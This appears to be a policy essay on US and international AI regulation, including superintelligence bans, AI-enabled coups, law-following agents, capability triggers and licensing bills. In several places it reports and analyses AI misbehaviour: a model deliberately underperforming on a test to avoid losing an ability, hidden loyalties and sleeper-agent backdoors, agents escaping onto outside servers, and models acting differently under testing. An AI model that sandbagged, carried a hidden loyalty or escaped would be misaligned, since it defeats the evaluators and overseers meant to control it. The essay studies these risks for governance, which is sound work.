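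Aguirre's caps share the main weakness of compute thresholds, and it matters more here because nothing else backs them up. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, after two years a developer at the training cap could reach performance that would have taken 8 × 10^27 operations at the start. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level in those two years. The cap also left developers little room from the beginning. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had taken about 5 × 10^26 operations, half the proposed maximum.

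### The dispute over bright lines

Supporters of bans value their clarity. Stuart Russell, in *Make AI Safe or Make Safe AI?* (2024), recommends prohibiting behaviour that anyone can recognise, such as self-replication or breaking into other computers, and making developers show in advance that their systems won't do it. If they can't, he thinks they don't understand their systems well enough to release them. In October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, Dean Ball objected that nobody could turn it into workable policy. Both can be right, because a court can establish whether a program broke into a server far more easily than whether it surpasses humanity in most domains. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave the hard cases to a department with scientific advisers, but developers would then start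 work knowing less about what was banned.

A statutory ban is also difficult to weaken. Casar says that letting companies base their commitments on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reports. Once Congress has prohibited a category of system, only Congress can lift the prohibition, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. This makes it harder for a company to win an exception just before a profitable launch, but it would also make a badly worded definition harder to fix.

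Bans may suit treaties better than detailed safety rules do, because countries with different legal systems can promise not to build the same thing. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in Britain and the United States now seek to ban superintelligent AI, and these bills could give negotiators a common starting point. Casar compares his aim with Cold War agreements. One such agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, contained a clear prohibition but no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, so a treaty on AI would need some means of verification.

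Opponents point out that developers don't choose all of a model's abilities, so a company could break a ban on a capability without meaning to. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's GPT-3 models learned to add three-digit numbers. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters succeeded less than 1% of the time, one with 13 billion succeeded 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, succeeded 80% of the time.

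Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit, progress looked gradual and easier to predict. This helps regulators who want early warning, because tests of the separate steps of an escape may show improvement long before a model can complete the whole escape. The problem remains, though, because a model that fails at the last step is legal and its successor may not be. A ban that required developers to stop and report when they found a forbidden ability would be fairer to them than one that punished them because the ability appeared, but it would also allow some dangerous training runs.

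Another concern is that a ban would move the work abroad. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. If he is right about the stakes, an American ban would let a rival win. The bill tries to address this by making international agreements and export controls part of US policy, so that other countries would find superintelligence harder to build. Some critics of the bill want the agreement first. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, has called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping but declined to endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary", Roll Call reports. Still, an American pause would slow the companies that Trump says are in the lead, which are the most likely to reach a dangerous capability first.

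The benefits lost to a ban are harder to weigh. Amodei, who opposes a pause, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into five to ten. If he is right, a ban would mean that some people die of diseases that such a system would have cured. Casar replies that his bill would leave most AI alone and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. Aguirre goes further and argues that narrower tools under human control could deliver most of what people want from AI. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, lend this some support. But AlphaFold had a well-defined problem and plenty of data, and much medical research has neither.

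## Limits on using AI to seize political power

A ban on superintelligence would not stop people from using weaker AI systems to seize power. Criminal law already forbids such a seizure. In the United States, people who conspire to overthrow the government by force can go to prison for up to 20 years. But if they succeed, they control the prosecutors, so the threat of prison mainly deters people who expect to fail. Rules against takeover by people therefore have to apply earlier, to the AI systems that plotters would need and to the companies and officials who control those systems.

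### Why refusal matters

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had not done so. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law, and it ended after about six hours.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove a safeguard against coups, which is that plotters need help from people who may refuse. If each person a plotter needs has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 99.5% with 50 people (1 − 0.9^50) and 27% with three. Real refusals aren't independent, and one refusal may not stop a coup, but a plotter who needs fewer people has less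 to fear from refusals. The argument assumes that AI systems can do most of the work, including physical work through drones and robots. If the plotter still needs soldiers to control the streets, their refusal could still stop the coup.

The report identifies three risk factors. The simplest is an AI system that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him, and call it an efficiency measure. He wouldn't have to hide the systems' loyalty, since most buyers want software that obeys the person in charge.

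A hidden loyalty is hard to detect because the model behaves normally in tests. Someone inside an AI company trains it to serve them only when a certain situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agent" models that worked in a similar way, with a cue that triggered the unwanted behaviour. If an army used a model secretly loyal to the AI company's chief executive to fly its drones, the executive might be able to take command of them during a crisis. Hidden loyalties could also spread, because developers use existing models to build new ones, and a disloyal model could sabotage its successor's training.

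The remaining danger is exclusive access. If a company's unreleased model is far better than rival models at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, a few people there could run thousands of copies and gain a large advantage before others catch up.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, to check for hidden loyalties, and to share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three suppliers each provide a third of an army's drones, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's model leaves two thirds of the drones unaffected. This protection disappears if all three suppliers build on the same company's model.

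These rules also have drawbacks. Sharing a model widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it gives more people a chance to misuse it. A company's chief executive can usually change the company's own rules, which is the main reason to put them into law.

In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person who seized power with AI would make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power themselves, because that person would have to trust the AI and would have few people available to control it. If this is right, rules against human coups also reduce the risk of AI takeover.

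### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from a president. An agent would be loyal to the people it works for, but only within the law. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

The threat of prison and lawsuits helps deter human officials from violating people's rights, but it doesn't deter AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. But the statute applies only to a "person". If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue the agent, the state might be immune, and the medical staff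 could say that the agent had deceived them.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, because rights and duties can be separated. The law protects corpses without imposing duties on them, so it could also give duties to something that has no rights. It would have to attribute actions to the agent itself and specify the agent's duties. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law without deciding whether it could own property or sue. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an existing analogue in Spain, where tax law imposes duties on undivided estates and other entities without legal personality.

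Many offences also require intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating intent as a disposition to pursue some end and avoid whatever would frustrate it. Courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct, and could do the same with an AI agent.

A court can't imprison an AI agent, however, so the law must also impose duties on the people responsible for it. Suppose an interior minister tells an agent to delete opposition voters from the electoral register, and it obeys. If the agent has a duty to follow election law, the deletion is a breach even if nobody can prove what the minister said. A separate rule could punish whoever deployed an agent that would obey such an order. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that courts could set aside official acts by such agents, which would restore the voters to the register.

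They doubt that penalties after the fact would be enough, because officials often have immunity and an agent's lawbreaking may be hard to detect. They would allow an agent to do sensitive government work only after it had reached a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law. In a shorter piece, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that the agent must obey the law even when instructed to break it.

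It is less clear who would run the test. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a private or governmental certifying body, and chips that run only certified agents. But if the certifier works for the president whose orders the agents are supposed to refuse, its certificates provide little assurance. A certifier that reports to the legislature would be safer, though it would need access to secret military systems and would have to repeat its tests whenever a ministry retrained an agent. An agent that follows the law only during tests could fool even a careful certifier.

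A simpler rule would forbid governments from using AI agents at all. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical because the public would lose useful services, officials may need AI to oversee other AI, and rival governments might use AI agents anyway.

### When the law is unclear or changes

Agents also need a way to decide what the law is. An agent that relies on its own reading of a statute may reach an odd conclusion and act on it in thousands of offices at once. It could instead predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance of a bribed judge or a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. This approach would also give judges a lot of power, because a single ruling could change how every government agent behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such cases first. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at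 a workshop in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through a Justice Department office. Suppose this office announces that the president may postpone an election during an emergency. A human official who disagrees can resign and tell the press. If AI agents have to accept the announcement, the president can remove their limits with a memo. If Congress tells them to reject the announcement, it may be intruding on the president's constitutional authority, a question O'Keefe and colleagues leave open.

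Law-following agents offer even less protection against people who change the law. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even ones that departed from the constitution. The act passed with the two-thirds majority required for constitutional changes, after the government had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. An agent that checked only the vote would have treated the cabinet's later decrees as valid.

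*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, suggests that military AI systems could stay out of genuine constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. That would restore the old safeguard only if the army still had enough human soldiers, and somebody would have to decide which crises were genuine.

### Keeping people in command of force

Other rules reserve certain decisions for people. A US defence law of December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The law sets no penalty for violating this policy. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey proposed a stricter rule that would have banned the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with any autonomous system that people did not meaningfully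 control. Congress did not pass their bill.

For conventional weapons, the Pentagon has relied on a directive, whose 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A defence secretary can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, so a statute would be harder to change. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force. The House passed its version of the bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed the defence bill as unfinished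 business.

Rules like these are better suited to preventing takeover by AI than takeover by people. A president who orders armed drones to fire on protesters is a human in command, so the order could satisfy the rule. To preserve people's ability to block such an order by refusing it, a law would have to require the cooperation of many people whom the president can't quickly replace. The nuclear policy helps a little because it covers the people who carry out the president's decision, but a few obedient officers might be enough to carry it out.

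### Contract limits and the Anthropic dispute

AI companies can also limit military and surveillance use in their contracts and train their models to refuse prohibited work. The main test of this approach began in February 2026, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to back down over concerns that the Pentagon might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

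The company challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the company's exclusion from military contracts. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block military work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted under the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they held that the law depended on what Anthropic did, regardless of its reasons.

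The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

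The Pentagon has a serious argument, because an army can't safely depend on a supplier that might disable its equipment during a war, and voters didn't choose Anthropic to set military policy. The Pentagon's fear resembles the worry about hidden loyalties, since in both cases a company could control a weapon after selling it. But Anthropic stated its limits openly, so the buyer could take them into account.

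Contract limits are weak protection against a coup, even when a company wins in court, because a government can buy from a less demanding supplier. A statute that banned the same uses for every supplier would close that gap, and elected legislators rather than companies would set the limit.

### Could a regulator help a government seize power?

The main objection to strong AI oversight is that it could produce the takeover it is supposed to prevent. Suppose one agency can inspect every leading developer, block any model and direct how companies use their models. A president who controls the agency could find out which company has the strongest model, block its rivals on safety grounds, and order a version that doesn't refuse illegal commands. Each step would look like ordinary regulation, but the president would end up with exclusive access to the best AI. The economist Bryan Caplan argued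 more broadly in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that the safest course was freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny for governments.

The Anthropic dispute provides evidence for both sides. The government used procurement law to pressure a developer, without needing an AI regulator, so leaving AI unregulated wouldn't stop officials from pressuring companies, and it would make plotters inside a company harder to detect. But the California ruling suggests that officials will use the tools they have against a company that criticises them. Control over a licence that a company needs to operate would be a much stronger tool than cutting off its military contracts.

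The danger a regulator poses depends on its powers. Inspection on its own mostly lets more people know what a developer is doing, provided that inspectors can report to someone besides the president. The power to block models is riskier because an official can use it selectively. The most dangerous power is the power to tell companies what to build and whom to serve. Preventing a disaster should rarely require it, since a regulator can usually stop a dangerous model without taking control of it.

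Legislators can divide authority so that one agency inspects developers and another decides whether to block a model. This doesn't help much if the president can dismiss the heads of both. State regulators are more independent, and the main bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in force. But a state has little chance of inspecting a secret military project.

Courts can check an agency's power over a company, as they would under Anthropic's draft bill. But a judge can only act if someone brings a case, and a company that is helping the president seize power won't bring one. Courts are also slow, and often defer to the executive on national security. The Washington court ruled about seven months after the Anthropic dispute began, and by then the Pentagon had started removing Claude from its work.

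Reports to the legislature could reveal a plot that never reaches a court, especially if inspectors send them directly to members of both parties. But Congress would still have to act on the reports, and it can't itself enforce a statute against an executive that refuses to obey, as War on the Rocks points out. It has to cut off money, hold hearings or impeach. Lawmakers from the president's party may be unwilling to do any of these, because a president who opposes them can end their careers in a primary election.

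With an expiry date, an agency keeps its powers only if legislators vote to renew them. However, a coup could happen before that date, and the vote offers no protection once the legislature has lost its independence. Germany's Enabling Act was due to expire in April 1937, but by then the Nazis controlled parliament, which renewed it. Expiry can also remove protection, because if a whole AI law lapses, inspections end along with the power to block models. Legislators could avoid this by making inspection permanent and putting an expiry date only on the powers that a president could most easily abuse.

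## Capability triggers and government approval

Legislators can attach conditions to an AI ability instead of banning it. Under a capability trigger, a company's duties depend on its model's test results. A stricter approach makes the company wait for government approval of every new model, whatever the results.

### How a conditional rule works

Suppose legislators want to stop AI agents from escaping onto outside servers. They first define the ability, such as copying the model's own files to a server the developer doesn't control and keeping the copy running there. Then they set a test in which evaluators give the model 100 attempts in an imitation of a company network with realistic security. If it succeeds even once, the developer must have safeguards such as a program that checks every command the agent issues and a cap on outgoing data too low for the model's files to pass. Until an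 inspector confirms that these work, the developer may not use the model for ordinary work inside the company.

A threshold of one escape in 100 attempts can miss a model that escapes once in every 1,000, because that model has a 90% chance of completing 100 attempts without escaping (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). If the company then ran 10,000 copies and each made one attempt, about ten would escape. The test therefore has to match the scale on which the company will use the model.

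A model may also become dangerous between tests. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, which means computation adjusted for better training methods. The company aimed to set its warning line low enough that reaching the dangerous level would take about six times as much effective compute as reaching the line, so that a test would fall between the two.

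Some models have also scored badly on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave several models an arithmetic test and a document saying that the developers would remove the arithmetic ability of any model that scored above 50%. Nobody told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to underperform, but it scored 34%, compared with 99% when it had no reason to fail. A capability trigger creates the same kind of incentive. Evaluators can respond by retraining a copy of the model on the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring out an ability that a model had been trained to hide. But evaluators can retrain a model only if the law gives them access to the model itself and not just to its answers.

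### From company promises to law

Companies wrote the first rules of this kind for themselves. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment and later at Anthropic, gave the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model would have to make sure consumers couldn't easily get that help from it. Karnofsky thought people who disagreed about when such dangers would arrive could still agree in advance on what to do if they arrived. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

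Anthropic applied its rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and misuse. It could no longer rule out that the model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, though it hadn't established that it could. The safeguards were ready, so the company could keep its commitment without delaying the release.

The choice is much harder when the safeguards aren't ready, because the company has to stop. Anthropic originally promised to pause in that case, but it dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

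Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. It also said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. To critics, the change showed that a company keeps a voluntary trigger only until it threatens the company's interests. Both readings support a law that binds every developer, since it would remove much of the competitive reason for backing out. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff applied the same reasoning to independent monitors, arguing that Congress had to require them at every AI company. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Dario Amodei now argues that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk.

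Anthropic's complaint about its tests is also a problem for supporters of legal triggers, though, because a statute doesn't make a test more conclusive. Voluntary delays also still happen. InfoCom reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January to improve security and alignment. But the company chose how long to wait, and nobody could have forced it to.

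California tried to put a condition of this kind into law in 2024 with S.B. 1047, which was vetoed. The bill would have prohibited companies from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Amodei's outline of November 2026 is closer to a true if-then rule. The government could block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Someone would still have to set those limits, and if each company set its own, the law would only hold the company to a promise that it could weaken a year later.

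### The voluntary review of June 2026

The closest thing to an approval system in the United States is voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design, by 1 August, a framework for working with frontier developers before they release models, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, who can use it to strengthen their cyber defences. A rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

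The order's capability trigger is a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, which agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) must develop and use to decide which models are "covered", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Because the benchmark is secret, developers will find it harder to train a model to pass it, but they also can't tell beforehand whether the framework covers their model, and outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible.

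According to MeriTalk, the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order sets up significant mechanisms, including NSA benchmarks and a review period before release. Congress could make these mandatory.

### What the bills would require

A law that requires approval must specify what the company submits, who decides, what standard they apply, and when the company must stop and wait. The proposals before Congress differ widely on these points.

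| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Earliest point of control | What can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate, 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Release | No approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Discussion draft, 2 December | Government evaluators | Internal deployment | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary |
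| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Introduced in the House, 10 November | NSA | Release | Failure to carry out NSA recommendations, if the review is on time |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Department of Energy | Release | Refusal to take part or to hand over material |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Framework, not yet a bill | Government facilities | The company's right to operate | No charter for the company, or no approval for a high-risk system |
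| Executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary | Federal agencies | Release to trusted partners | Nothing in the order |

Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

S. 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the lightest form of control. Developers would have to give the Energy Secretary their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. But the text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sets no standard that a model must meet in testing. A developer could release a model the day after it tried to deceive its testers, provided that the developer had taken part in the programme and handed over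 what the department requested. The department would then report the risks it had found and, within 360 days of enactment, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

The bill is therefore mainly a way for Congress to find out what to regulate, which may be why its definitions are so loose. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would cover most software bugs. Such a broad definition does little harm as a category in a report, but it would be unworkable as a reason to refuse a licence. The power to demand model weights is more worrying, because a department that held the weights of every leading model would attract spies and give a president who wanted to seize power ready access to the best AI.

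Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the NSA review models before their first release and again after any substantial modification. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A good test of hacking skill would show whether a model has some of the abilities it would need to escape, but the review would not have to examine whether it was likely to try.

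The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework has a similar default. Fatima Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity. She counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each substantially modified a model every month, the NSA would face 60 reviews a year. Three teams that needed 40 days per review could finish about 27 (3 × 365 ÷ 40), and companies could release the other 33 models without a completed review. If each laboratory made such changes only four times a year, the same teams could review all 20. The number of models released without a completed review therefore depends heavily on how the rules define "substantial".

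Schiff's MONITOR Act has no such gap, at least as Hashim and colleagues describe it. It would create a full licensing system, in which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice. Private verification organisations would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. The revised FRONTIER Act has a similar structure but no binding federal safety standards.

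The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published its text a day before Schiff introduced his bill, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models both before internal use and before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. The draft also includes limits on how fast abilities may grow, emergency halting orders and new liability rules. Representative Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, has described a narrower aim. She wants companies to show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A company can do a great deal with a model before it is widely used, so a final bill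 that followed her wording would be much weaker than the draft.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies as well as models, much as the government charters national banks. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and a new federal authority would approve or reject charters for smaller companies. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company".

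A charter lets Congress examine how a company is run, which a test of one model can't show. But decisions about single companies can be swayed by favouritism. When Congress voted in 1832 to renew the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, President Andrew Jackson, a bitter opponent of the bank, vetoed the bill. If Congress approved AI charters by statute, a president could veto the charter of a company that refused to help with something illegal.

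### Safety cases and the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A licensing law requires the company to show that its model is safe enough, while a law that allows release by default requires the government to show that the model is dangerous.

Under the draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October 2026, officials would have to prove that a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, and that it would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If evaluators found that a model hid some of its actions in 3% of tests, and nobody could explain why, officials would struggle to prove that a disaster was imminent, so the company could probably go ahead. A licensing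 authority could refuse approval until the company had an explanation. The draft's list of causes also leaves out a coup with an obedient model, unless the plotters used a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

A company spokesperson called the draft's proposals "sensible policies", but Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Amodei's outline six weeks later went further. Under it, a model could be blocked because it had outgrown its safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent.

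Companies in other dangerous industries often meet their burden of proof with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong on its own platform and explain why its precautions are enough, instead of following a list of rules written for every platform.

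*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could make to show, for example, that an agent won't escape while it does research inside the company. The simplest is that the agent can't escape, which the developer could support by showing that it fails every part of an escape test, even after retraining on the task. This argument stops working as the developer's models improve. The developer could then argue that its controls would stop an agent that did try, and support this by training a copy to escape and letting the copy attack the company's defences. A third argument is that the agent is trustworthy and wouldn't try, but nobody can yet establish this for a capable model. Finally, the developer could rely on the judgment of other AI systems, if it had good reason to trust them.

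A regulator can use a safety case to find the assumption that the rest of the argument depends on. If the argument depends on a monitoring program, inspectors know to attack that program first. Safety cases also let a company gradually replace one argument with another as its models change, which would be difficult under a fixed list of safeguards.

The people who write a safety case may start by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire risks because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with a long record of safe flying must be safe. AI developers could make the same mistake with a model that has behaved well for months. A regulator can guard against this by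 paying a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous.

### Lessons from drugs and nuclear reactors

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports Jayapal's framework and compares AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which have long had to meet public conditions before doing business. Drug law provides some evidence about approval deadlines. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had not yet been linked to birth defects. The law then let companies start selling a drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States. In 1962, Congress abolished automatic approval and required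 companies to prove that their drugs worked.

Today's drug law still uses a deadline at an earlier stage. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies unless the FDA stops it, but it can't sell the drug without approval, however long that takes. Legislators could do the same for AI by letting small, closely watched uses go ahead by default but requiring approval for wide use.

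Nuclear law requires approval even earlier. Under the traditional American procedure, a power company needs one permit to build a reactor and a second to operate it. The first would correspond to approval before training an AI model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can judge a reactor from its design because engineers understand the physics and have long records of how pumps and valves fail. It can therefore use numerical targets, such as less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that a model will escape.

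The comparison with drugs fails in other ways. A model may behave differently because it is being tested, unlike a pill. Patients take the same pill that the company tested, but developers often update a model after release or connect it to new tools. The FDA can have a harmful drug taken off the shelves, but nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied its weights. A model could also cause harm before its release, whereas a drug rarely harms anyone while it is still in the laboratory.

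### What approval costs

Approval also delays good products. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) concluded that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had harmed patients more than it helped them. Other researchers attribute part of the fall to other causes, but few doubt that patients can die because approval is slow.

If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 19% during a 30-day review and 41% during a 60-day one. A company that couldn't work on its next model during the review could fall roughly that far behind an equally fast foreign rival with no review. The delay is most problematic for models that find software flaws, because hospitals and power companies need these models to repair their systems before attackers find the same flaws. The June order addresses this by giving trusted partners access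 before the public, and a licensing law could do the same.

Large companies may also gain from rules that only they can afford to follow. Fatima Khan compares audits and pre-release evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it is about to join the frontier. A high threshold protects small companies below it but not those that cross it, so she thinks much depends on who pays. Public funding for a company's first review would help, and for around five laboratories it wouldn't cost the government much. She also warns that when an agency can keep revising its standards, the most technically capable company will have the most influence over them. Formal consultation makes that influence harder to exert, but it also slows every revision.

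Immature tests are harder to fix with money, especially the tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Even the definitions may take years. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident companies had to report. A licensing authority that had to wait for good tests would approve nothing, or would approve everything if applications were granted by default after a deadline. It would do better to begin with cyberattacks and weapons, for which tests are more developed, and to require stronger safeguards when a test can't rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

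### Models that never leave the company

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) strongly supports S. 2938 but criticizes the bill's review at release as too late for dangers that begin inside the company. It argues that superintelligence would be a threat even before a company began to use it internally, and calls for developers to disclose their plans before training starts. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model internally for as long as it liked.

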